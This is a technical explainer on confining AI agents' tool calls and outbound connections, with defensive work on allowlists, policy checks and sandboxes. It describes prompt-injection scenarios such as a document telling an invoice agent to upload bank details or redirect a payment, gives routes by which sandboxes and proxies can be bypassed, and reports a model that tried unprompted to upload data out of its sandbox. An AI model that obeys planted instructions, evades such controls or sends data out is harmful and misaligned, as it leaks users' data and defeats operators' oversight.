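# Network boundaries for AI agents' tool calls, and recording which rule allowed each one

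## Tool calls, outbound connections and least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model produces text that can include a request for an action, the software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Each such request is a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. The model cannot open the mailbox or write the file itself, so it needs tool calls for both.

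The agent runtime is the software around the model. It runs the loop, executes the tool calls and applies any limits its operator has set. Many tool calls open network connections, and a connection that can fetch a vendor's address can usually also send out a customer list. Operators therefore want to confine an agent to the tools and destinations it needs for its work, and to record why each call was allowed. A boundary here is any enforced limit that can allow or refuse a tool call or the connection it opens.

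### From the model's output to a connection

Some tools are functions inside the runtime. Others come from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents over an open standard and often run in a separate process or on another machine. The MCP documentation lists common servers for file systems, databases, GitHub, Slack and calendars. MCP is widely used, with close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits, according to its July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

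Those notes also include one complete call, a search for "otters". The model emits the name of a tool, `search`, and one argument, the query. The runtime parses this and either refuses the call or posts it to the MCP server over HTTP as a `tools/call` message. Since the July revision, the request must also carry the method and the tool name in two HTTP headers, so a gateway between the runtime and the server can authorize the call without parsing the body. The server then runs its search function. If that function depends on an outside service, the server's process looks up the service's address, opens a connection and sends the query. The answer comes back by the same route, and the runtime adds it to the model's next input.

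One tool call can produce two connections, the first from the runtime to the server and the second from the server to an outside host. The model supplied a tool name and the word "otters", and code that somebody else wrote picked the host.

The two connections can also leave from different places. On *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform for running agents, the agent's process runs in one container (an isolated set of processes with its own files) and the MCP servers run in others, which share only a local network interface with it. Secret keys go to the container that needs them, typically the MCP server's, and never to the agent's. Microsoft documents a similar split for the agents it hosts in Foundry, its agent platform. The agent's own outbound traffic leaves through the network interface of a small virtual machine, while calls to tool servers go through a separate proxy. Restricting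 one of these paths does not restrict the other.

The current specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. The specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and it leaves applications free to arrange the interaction as they like. A draft of the specification makes the "host", the program that coordinates the connections, responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. The host corresponds to the agent runtime.

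### The invoice agent

The example used throughout comes from *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026), a Microsoft walkthrough published on 24 September 2026 for a Foundry feature that was then in preview and not meant for production. An invoice agent looks up a vendor and checks a payment record. To do this, it needs two APIs, which are interfaces through which one program calls another. The finance API is at `finance.contoso.example`, and the vendor API is at `vendors.contoso.example`. The agent then reads a document that contains an unfamiliar upload link.

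The link is a problem because the model receives both the document and the user's instructions as text. Suppose a sentence beside the link asks the reader to upload the vendor's bank details "for verification". If the model complies, that is a prompt injection, meaning that text the agent read has made the model follow someone else's instructions. Imam also gives a version with no attacker, where a new helper library follows a URL that the developer did not expect, and the request looks much the same from outside.

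Training a model not to obey documents only goes so far, Christodorescu and colleagues explain, because users often want an agent to follow new instructions it finds along the way. An agent that summarizes an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, may learn from the page that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarize both. An attack differs in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and a model judges neither reliably. Developers have trained models to rank instructions by source, but Christodorescu and colleagues class these methods as best-effort heuristics without guarantees. They add that a model which ignores an injected command may still copy a poisoned value from the document into the arguments of an otherwise proper call. They also examined eleven real attacks on agents and found that sensitive information could flow where it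 should not in every one.

This is an argument for a limit that holds regardless of what the model has read. Egress is network traffic that leaves the place where the agent runs. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or actions. Default deny means the system refuses anything that no rule allows. The policy engine is the component that compares a request with the rules and returns allow or deny.

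Imam's policy for the invoice agent denies connections by default and has two allow rules, `allow-finance` and `allow-vendors`, each with one exact host name. The upload link matches neither rule. The default deny does not block the connections that the platform itself needs, which Foundry permits separately. Other products offer coarser choices. Microsoft documents three modes for its SRE Agent: unrestricted access, an allowlist of URLs that may contain wildcards, and a mode that sends all traffic except the platform's own through the customer's virtual network and firewall. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on the container system Kubernetes, denies traffic in both directions by default and typically allows no external egress from sandboxes, the isolated environments where agents run code.

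### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The principle behind these settings is least privilege, that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is the sixth of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Schroeder. The tutorial expanded a 1974 article in which Saltzer described the security of Multics, an early computer system that many users shared, and drew five design principles from it, as *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts.

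Their first reason is that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. Their second is that fewer programs hold each privilege, so there are fewer to audit if someone later asks whether it was misused. They compare the principle to the military rule of "need to know".

The same list includes default deny, under the name "fail-safe defaults", which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists what to exclude tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The invoice agent's problem is what the paper's glossary calls "confinement", which means allowing a borrowed program to have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information.

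This all assumes that someone can say what the job is. A phone app's developer can, because they built the app for a fixed set of tasks. They pick its permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent has no fixed program to analyze, because the model can in effect act as any program. They also argue that an agent has no developer who writes the policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security. They observe that in practice an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them.

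In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. Once the request arrives, the least-privilege policy is easy to write: the agent may open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy beforehand, and it has to change when the user then asks the same agent to summarize the issue. Wiping the agent's context and deriving a new policy is safe, but it discards what the agent had learned. Keeping the context means working out new permissions while it contains text from untrusted pages, which an attacker may have planted to widen those permissions.

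There is some disagreement about how bad this is. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that per-task permissions are more practical for agents than for human employees. Companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the necessary permissions when the task is assigned. The paper also argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. That seems right, but computing the permissions is the weak step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that it can be ambiguous which permissions a task needs, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader permissions than the user intended. It also recommends testing such schemes for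 false denials and the burden on users, as well as for the attacks they stop.

According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often pick an over-privileged tool when a less privileged one would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for permissions that follow the task as it evolves, with explicit authorization for any increase, though this describes a goal more than a way to reach it.

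The invoice agent avoids the worst of this, at least on the network, because it needs the same hosts even though its tasks vary from day to day. A person can write two rules for it and review them. The hosts are harder to list for an agent that researches arbitrary questions on the web. Christodorescu and colleagues point out, in discussing one of their attacks, that nobody can practically enumerate all safe URLs. The usefulness of a destination allowlist therefore depends heavily on how narrow the agent's job is.

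### Two checks on one call

An outbound tool call can go through two different checks. The runtime or a gateway checks whether the tool may run, perhaps with those particular arguments. A separate control on the network path checks whether the process may reach the destination. Each check uses information the other lacks, and it is easy to assume that a system with one has both.

In the earlier helper library example, the invoice agent calls its vendor lookup, which it is allowed to do, so the tool check passes. During the lookup, the library contacts a host that did not appear in the call. The tool check has already finished, so only a network rule can stop this connection. This is what Imam means by writing that a tool list is not a network boundary. A developer can put a destination check inside the function that sends web requests, but Imam notes that it covers only the calls that go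 through that function.

Suppose the finance API can change payment records as well as read them. Both operations go to `finance.contoso.example`, so a rule that allows the host name permits both. Letting the agent read a payment but not redirect it requires a rule about the tool or its arguments, which is the kind of rule that tool policy systems handle. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels at which to apply least privilege: which tools the model can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, what arguments the tool gets, how much data it returns, and what a sub-agent inherits. These levels cover a destination only when it appears in the call's arguments, as a recipient or a path.

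*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that the network is the natural place for egress control, and that today's defences sit almost entirely in applications and endpoints. The argument for network control is plainly correct for the helper library. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another case that supports it, a sandbox for browser agents called ceLLMate. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks means very little, but the resulting HTTP messages show what the agent is doing to the website, so ceLLMate applies its policies to those messages. However, a network check based only on the host name cannot distinguish a payment lookup from a payment change, so an operator who cares about the difference also needs the tool check.

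Some calls pass both checks and still do harm, such as a permitted vendor lookup with somebody's bank details pasted into a free-text field. Preventing this kind of data leak requires controls on content.

### Why record the rule behind an allowed call

Security logs tend to cover refusals more than allowed calls, because somebody may have to act on a refusal. But a refused connection carries no data out. If the vendor's bank details have left the company, they left in a call that some boundary allowed or that no boundary checked. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about mistakes applies here, because an allow rule that is too narrow breaks the agent's work and its author hears about it the same day, while one that is too broad breaks nothing and leaves a trace only in the record of what it allowed.

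Suppose an investigator finds that the invoice agent did connect to the unfamiliar upload host. If the log entry gives only the time, the host and the word "allowed", there are at least four possible explanations. Someone may have added a rule for that host on purpose, a wildcard rule meant for another service may have covered it by accident, or the default action may have been allow. The policy may also have been in audit mode, in which the system records its decisions but does not enforce them, so the upload would go through even though no rule permitted it. Imam's sample policy starts in this mode so that developers can watch the agent's calls before they switch enforcement on.

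The four cases need different repairs. The investigator would question the author of the first rule, narrow the wildcard, change the default, or turn on enforcement. To choose the right repair, the investigator needs to know the deciding rule, which the policy engine gives as the reason for its decision, or that no rule matched and the default or the audit setting applied. A decision record, the log entry for one decision, should include this information along with the request and the outcome, though formats differ in how they record it.

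The recorded rule also helps show whether anyone intended the access. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal, the entity to which a system grants authority, as the "unit of accountability". A log that identifies the agent records the principal but not the authority under which it acted. If an entry names `allow-vendors`, an investigator can find that rule in the policy file and, if the operator keeps a history of the file, see who added it and the reason they gave. If the call went to the vendor API, the investigator can treat the destination as intended and examine what the request contained. If the same rule allowed a call to the upload host, someone has widened it since Imam's version, and it is the rule to change.

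## Rules that decide whether a tool call may run

The agent runtime's rules are usually the first to apply to a tool call. At that point, the model has produced a tool name and arguments, but the tool has not run. The runtime checks the call against its rules, then runs it, asks a person for approval, or refuses it.

### Allow, ask and deny rules in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, fetches web pages, runs shell commands through a tool called Bash and can use MCP servers. Anthropic's documentation, as of 31 October 2026, describes three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user first, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

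If no rule matches a tool call, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code generally prompts the user, although a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `grep` runs without a prompt. This is closer to "default ask" than to default deny, and it suits a programmer at a keyboard better than an invoice agent that runs overnight. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. A third mode skips the prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

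The user's answers can also become rules. If the user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. Users may therefore have created some of the current rules with a click while doing other work.

Claude Code enforces these rules itself and does not rely on the model to follow them. A project can also give the model instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, but an instruction such as "never push to the main branch" only influences what the model attempts. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model.

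If a deny rule is a bare tool name, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's context. If the rule covers only some uses of a tool, as `Bash(rm *)` does, the tool stays available and Claude Code blocks matching calls when the model attempts them.

### From the tool's name to its arguments

Claude Code's rules take the form `Tool` or `Tool(specifier)`. An allow rule for `WebFetch` covers every page on the web, while `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` covers one site. The second form constrains an argument, which is very important for tools that can do several things.

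Imagine that the invoice agent's finance server offers a tool called `payment`, whose `action` argument can be `read` or `redirect`. In a simple notation, a rule about the tool alone would be:

`allow payment`

A rule that also constrains the argument would be:

`allow payment when action == "read"`

The agent then opens a document with a planted instruction, and the model emits `payment(action="redirect", id="P-1042", account="X-999")`. The first rule passes this call. The second does not match it, so the runtime refuses the call under default deny. The network rule `allow-finance` would not block it, because both actions go to the same host.

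Claude Code has no direct equivalent of the second rule for MCP server tools. Its allow rules cannot match arbitrary parameters because, according to Anthropic, one acceptable value does not establish that the whole call is safe. Claude Code also skips any MCP tool rule containing parentheses when it loads a settings file. An operator can pass a deny rule at startup, such as `mcp__finance__payment(action:redirect)`, but it blocks only what it lists. If the finance server later adds a `cancel` action, the rule will not cover it. The rule also does not match a call that omits the parameter, which could matter if the server fills in a default.

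The cleanest fix is to split the tool into `get_payment` and `redirect_payment` and allow only `get_payment` by name. If that isn't possible, the operator can write a hook, which is code that Claude Code runs before a tool call. The hook can apply any test to the call's arguments.

Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK can run into a related problem. They can list tools in a setting called `allowedTools`, and they can also supply a function, `canUseTool`, that checks individual calls. According to Anthropic, the SDK generally approves calls to a listed tool before it consults the function. If a developer lists `payment` and puts the test on `action` in the function, the test will not normally run. Taking the tool off the list fixes this.

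### What three frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and the code that executes tool calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit at fixed versions. The audit looked for anything between the model's output and the tool's side effect that checks argument values against a policy and refuses by default. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it found that all three frameworks control which tools the model can use, but none checks argument values by default.

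LangChain looks up the tool by name, generally validates the shape of the arguments and runs the tool. Its callbacks can observe a call, but their return value does not block it. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes on whatever arguments the model supplied. The Stripe toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company's services, has a list of permitted actions and relies on an API key with restricted scope. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplied. Checking the shape of the arguments can catch a malformed account number, but not a valid one that belongs to the wrong person.

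To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fixed the model's output to a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal path executed the call against a mock backend. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also refuses unlisted tools, amounts above a limit, and side-effecting calls that lack the key required to prevent repeated execution.

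The finding about defaults seems solid, since anyone can read the same versions of the code. But it describes a design choice more than a defect. The frameworks leave authorization to the developer, and LangChain offers optional middleware for human approval. The audit did not cover any checks that Stripe's remote MCP server may run internally.

There is less evidence for ScopeGate. It blocked all 48 evasion attempts that its author wrote by hand, and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that was told why its calls were blocked and tried again. Like any code, argument checks can have bugs. An earlier version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value for which any "greater than the ceiling" comparison is false.

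Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even if it is drafted offline beforehand, because an injection that can corrupt the call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. This is the safest position, but it requires somebody to write the permitted values by hand, which may be impractical for an agent with varied tasks.

### Letting a model draft the rules

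*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the other side of this argument. In the system it describes, a model drafts the rules for each task, and ordinary code enforces them and controls how they may change.

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. The second `payment` rule above is close to Progent's notation. Conditions can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, measure an array's length, or match a text pattern, and they can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule also has a fallback for blocked calls, which can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

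When a call arrives, Progent selects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules before the allow rules. It checks the call's arguments against each rule's conditions and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If none hold, Progent blocks the call. Progent doesn't use a model to make this decision, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

The model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, both of which Shi and colleagues assume to be trustworthy. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing what the tool returned. It reads the result and drafts a new policy only if it decides that an update might be needed. An attacker's text in the result can influence this draft, so Progent checks whether the new policy is wider than the old one.

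The check has an exact definition. Let *A(P)* be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. An update from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

and an expansion otherwise. The sets can be infinite, so Progent cannot compare them call by call. It turns each policy into a logical formula instead. For a tool *t* with arguments *v*, the formula *Φ(t, v)* is true when no forbid rule for *t* matches *v* and at least one allow rule does. The update is a narrowing if, for every tool and all possible arguments, *Φ′(t, v)* implies *Φ(t, v)*. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can make a logical formula true, can settle this by looking for a counterexample, a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not.

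If an update to the invoice agent's policy changed `action == "read"` to `action in ["read", "redirect"]`, the solver would find that the policy newly allows a `redirect` call and report an expansion. If the update instead restricted `read` to a single payment, the solver would find no newly allowed call. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions to an approver, which can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a blanket yes or no.

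This answers part of Mellafe Zuvic's objection, because an injection cannot widen the policy without an approval. But the solver only checks whether access has grown, not whether it should have. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The list asks for a summary on Slack, so the agent legitimately needs new tools. A later email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows that instruction and proposes to allow `send_email`, the solver classifies the update as an expansion, just as it did the Slack update, and the approver has to tell them apart.

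Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, and plants instructions in what the tools return. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o powered the agent and generated the policies. On AgentDojo, a general policy also allowed harmless read-only tools in every task. Without Progent, 39.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB. With it, the shares fell to 1.0% and 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. Many of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

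In these runs Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The results are more impressive because they didn't depend on a careful user, but the solver's verdict had no effect on them, so the headline figures measure how well GPT-4o drafts policies. Most of the benefit came from the first draft, which on its own cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

The solver matters more in the other configurations. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack success rate of the fully automatic settings. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, though Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow money transfers to arbitrary recipients. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not have had much to review. The experiments do not test whether a real user would read the expansion requests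 carefully.

### Checking calls against a plan

A more cautious design lets the model write the policy only once. Shavit's *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (4 November 2026) derives a plan from the user's request before the agent has read any tool output, so text planted in a document cannot enlarge the plan.

The plan is an intent graph. Each node is a goal that the request implies, and lists the tools that may serve that goal and any limits on their arguments. The edges record which goals must come first. A model writes the graph in one pass from the request, the agent's system message and the full catalogue of tools. It is instructed to list only tools that the task plausibly needs, and to fix an argument only where the request determines its value. The plans average 4.1 tools, from catalogues of 11 to 28.

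Ordinary code then checks each call, taking a median of 5.7 microseconds. It blocks a call if the tool is not in the plan or if an earlier goal is still incomplete, and it flags a call whose arguments break a limit. It also checks whether the call would unlock administrative privileges and whether it reuses values from a call the audit has already rejected.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to email an attacker, and the agent calls `send_email`. The audit blocks this call because the tool is not in the plan, and it allows the two lookups.

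Strict plans also block legitimate work. To measure how much, Shavit replayed logged runs of an older GPT-4o agent on 76 AgentDojo tasks and worked out which calls each version of the audit would have stopped. In the table, an attack gets through if the audit would have neither flagged nor blocked its first harmful call. The last two rows exempt lookups of the user's own data, such as calendars and messages, on the reasoning that they do no harm until the agent writes or sends something.

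| Checks applied | Attacks that got through | Legitimate tasks flagged or blocked | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| All checks, including order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, own-data lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| All checks, own-data lookups exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

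The list of tools provides most of the protection. Requiring a fixed order stops a few more attacks but nearly doubles the share of legitimate tasks that the audit blocks, so it is not worthwhile. Exempting lookups does not weaken protection by this measure, because the audit still checks the harmful step that follows.

Shavit's preferred version, in the fifth row, lets through 4.3% of attacks and blocks 8.8% of legitimate tasks. Flagged calls count as stopped in the first figure, but flagged tasks are left out of the second, so an operator gets both rates only if someone reviews the flags promptly. If the runtime withholds every flagged call, about a quarter of legitimate tasks are disrupted.

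AgentDojo's tool for fetching web pages looks read-only, but the address it requests can carry data out. When Shavit added this tool to those exempt from the full audit, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. Operators should check which "read-only" tools contact an outside host before allowing them freely.

To reduce false alarms, Shavit passes flagged and blocked calls to a reasoning model, which can clear a call or leave the decision in place. This reviewer sees the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the current call, but never the tools' output, so text planted in a document cannot reach it directly. The calls' arguments can still contain words that the agent copied from an attacker, and Shavit did not test attacks aimed at the reviewer. On one set of plans for the preferred version, the reviewer cleared 7 of 28 legitimate calls and none of 226 harmful ones. The share of legitimate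 tasks with a flag or block fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, and each review added a few seconds.

It is unclear whether these rules work better than a simpler method. AgentDojo comes with a filter that asks a model to choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. Shavit rescored the filter's published runs and found that 6.5% of attacks succeeded, with no loss of legitimate work. Shi and colleagues tested the same filter with a later version of GPT-4o and found that it lost more legitimate work than Progent and stopped fewer attacks. Shavit does not claim to beat the filter, and the two sets of figures are hard to compare. Scoring by replay overstates security because it leaves out anything the agent might try after a block, and it understates how much work would get done because every blocked task counts as a failure.

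Shavit also ran a live test with a newer agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to stop. The pilot used only one standard attack text, and wording matters a lot, so this result doesn't show that the problem has gone away. In a companion benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarizes, the share of trials in which GLM-4.7 attempted an unauthorized call rose from 28% to 100% when the planted text presented the action as necessary for the user's task. With that wording, the average was 60% across twelve cheaper models and 19% across fifteen flagship ones. These were attempts in a test environment, not actual losses, but businesses may well choose the cheaper models for routine work such as invoices.

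### Connections that no tool call declares

All these checks work on a tool's name and arguments. Shi and colleagues justify this by observing, correctly, that every external effect of an agent passes through a tool call. However, a call does not always describe its effects. The arguments mostly do so for AgentDojo's tools, which deal with mail, calendars, files, chat, travel and banking. For example, the arguments to `send_email` specify the recipient. A shell tool's effects can be harder to identify because its argument is a string that can contain a whole program.

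Claude Code splits compound commands, so a rule that allows one command does not also allow a second one joined to it. But Anthropic calls rules meant to constrain a shell command's arguments fragile. For example, a rule meant to restrict the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses fails to match if an option comes before the address, or if the address begins with `https` where the rule has `http`. Deny rules cover the usual way of invoking a program but can miss others. Anthropic also warns that a `WebFetch` rule does not limit network access if Bash is allowed, because a shell command can reach any address without using `WebFetch`.

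Better pattern matching would not solve the problem, because a command can match a rule exactly and still run arbitrary code. A developer might reasonably allow `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, but those tests can contain any code, including code that contacts an outside host. The invoice agent's helper library poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of June 2026, explains that Claude Code decides on permission before a command runs, based on the command's text, whereas the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process and every program it starts. Some tool calls can also bypass a checker. Progent can run between an existing agent and its MCP servers, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in this mode it cannot protect tools built into the agent.

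The objection rules out using tool rules as a network boundary for an agent with a shell. It is much weaker against using them for narrow tools such as `payment`, whose arguments specify what the call will do. The invoice agent doesn't need a shell, so its operator can deny `Bash` by name and leave it with a few tools whose arguments a person can check. The operator would still need to limit the process or its network path to stop the helper library's connection.

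## Forcing an agent's traffic through one checked exit

An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that receives an agent's outbound requests and forwards or refuses each one. It can apply the invoice agent's two network rules to the helper library's connection as well as to the connections the agent requested. But it can only check traffic that reaches it, so the operator has to make sure all the traffic goes through it.

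### Why proxy settings are not a boundary

Programs usually get a proxy's address from two environment variables, `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. Environment variables are named settings that a process receives from whatever started it, but a program uses them only if it is written to do so. According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, as of November 2026, most tools, including `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and `git`, use these two. The `fetch()` function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores them by default and connects directly.

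If the invoice agent's helper library uses `fetch()`, its requests will bypass the proxy even without an attacker. A program can also clear the variables before it starts another program.

Even a better proxy needs network controls that force the agent's traffic through it. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* (2026) describes an open-source proxy that scans agents' traffic for leaked keys and other problems. Its developer, Joshua Waldrep, criticizes security tools that an agent has to call, because a manipulated agent can skip them. Pipelock sits outside the agent for that reason, but a program can still bypass it unless the operator isolates the agent's network with operating system, container or Kubernetes controls.

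### A Linux process with no network interface

The Linux kernel can give a group of processes its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces and routes. If none of those interfaces connects to the outside, the processes have no interface for sending traffic out. They can still use a Unix socket, which appears as a file and connects processes on the same machine without a network interface.

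Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands combines the two, a design that Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced. On Linux it relies on a program called bubblewrap to isolate the command and another called socat to relay its traffic. Suppose the invoice agent's operator builds the same arrangement on a machine of their own:

1. A proxy starts on the host, outside the sandbox. Its allowlist contains `finance.contoso.example` and `vendors.contoso.example`, and it listens on a Unix socket.
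2. Bubblewrap starts the agent's command in a new network namespace. The only interface there is loopback, which programs on one machine use to talk to each other. As McVittie (2024) explained on a Linux security mailing list, bubblewrap sets up loopback and then gives up its own privileges before it starts the command.
3. The operator's launcher mounts the socket file into the sandbox, so that processes inside can open it.
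4. A relay inside the sandbox listens on a loopback port and copies whatever arrives there to the socket.
5. The launcher sets `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` to that port.

To look up a payment, the agent's code sends a `CONNECT` request for `finance.contoso.example` to the port. The relay passes the request to the proxy, which finds the name on its allowlist, opens the outside connection and carries the encrypted traffic in both directions. A request for the unfamiliar upload host takes the same path, but the proxy refuses it.

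If the helper library ignores the proxy variables, it tries to look up the upload host's address itself and fails, because the sandbox has no route to a name server. A connection to a numeric address fails too. Programs still need the variables to reach the network, but ignoring them no longer lets a program get around the proxy. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for Docker containers started with `--network none`.

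A recent case shows the value of having no other route out. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, published on 1 November 2026, describes a test by the AI company Cohere in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model tried, unprompted, to upload a test string to a cloud storage address. Cohere's sandbox had no route out, so the upload failed regardless of why the model attempted it. Cohere saw such attempts in fewer than one in 100,000 calls and could not say whether they were deliberate or left over from training.

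Any other Unix socket inside the sandbox is another possible exit, a weak point that an operator can control. For example, Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket effectively gives a program access to the whole host. Claude Code can block Unix sockets on Linux, but only if the user has installed an optional filter.

The other weak point is the file system. A sandboxed command that can edit a shell's start-up file can leave instructions there for a later shell to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore limits writes to the working directory by default and stops sandboxed commands from changing Claude Code's settings files.

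### Seatbelt on macOS, and virtual machines

On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a built-in framework that has the kernel check a process's operations against a profile. The process keeps the Mac's ordinary network interfaces, but the kernel blocks outside connections that skip the proxy, so those connections fail, as they do on Linux.

The two differ more on loopback. A Linux sandbox has its own loopback interface, whereas a program under Seatbelt shares the Mac's. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a set of notes on the package that contains Anthropic's sandbox, points out that on macOS, a setting that lets programs run a local server also lets them connect out over loopback. They might then reach a database or another proxy on the same Mac.

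Under Seatbelt, some command-line programs written in Go, such as `gh` and `terraform`, may also fail to verify encrypted connections. Anthropic suggests listing them in the `excludedCommands` setting, which runs them outside the sandbox. They then work, but the sandbox's network limits no longer apply to them.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. But the machine usually has a network interface, which the operator must restrict. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes how one developer did this on a Mac. The Squid proxy runs on the host and accepts only `CONNECT` requests for a short list of domains. Inside the virtual machine, firewall rules drop all outgoing traffic except traffic to the proxy, loopback and local Docker networks, and name lookups. The developer plans to tighten the exception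 for name lookups because they can carry data out.

These rules disappeared when the machine restarted. The developer wrote a service to reload them and added a warning that flashes in the command prompt if the service fails. A colleague suggested cutting off the whole network on failure, but that also cut the connection the developer used to control the machine. The rules are also inside the virtual machine, so they work only while the agent cannot act as the machine's administrator.

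Removing the agent's network interface, where possible, is safer than relying on firewall rules. If a firewall rule fails to load, all traffic gets out, and the failure may go unnoticed because the agent still works. A broken relay in the Linux design blocks all traffic, so somebody notices. Anthropic describes a virtual machine that avoids the problem because it has no external interface and communicates only with a proxy on the host, through a virtual socket. In a cloud, the operator can put agents on a private network with no internet gateway and have the provider's firewall block all traffic except to the proxy. The agent then cannot change the rules by taking over its own machine.

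### Which processes inherit the limit

A child process inherits its parent's network namespace on Linux, or its parent's Seatbelt profile on macOS. If the agent runs `npm test`, the network limit covers the test runner, the scripts it starts and any program those scripts start. Claude Code's subagents, helper agents within the same session, use the same sandbox settings for their shell commands.

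A program inherits limits from the process that started it, so those limits may not apply when a sandboxed command hands its work to something that is already running. The `docker` command, for example, asks a background service to start containers. Because that service is not a child of the sandboxed command, the containers do not inherit the command's limits. On Windows machines running Linux through WSL2, a Linux command can normally ask Windows to start a program in much the same way, but Claude Code's sandbox blocks the socket that carries the request.

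### Tools that run outside the sandbox

The same reasoning explains the largest gap in coverage. A sandbox around shell commands does not limit tools that run elsewhere.

| Where the connection starts | Example | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| A shell command or its children | `npm test` | The sandbox and its proxy |
| The agent runtime | Claude Code's `WebFetch` | The runtime's own domain rules, or a sandbox around the whole runtime |
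| An MCP server on the operator's machine | A finance server in its own process | A sandbox or container around the server |
| An MCP server elsewhere | A server that a software vendor hosts | The egress policy of whoever runs it |
| The model provider's machines | A hosted web search | The provider's settings, or leaving the tool off |

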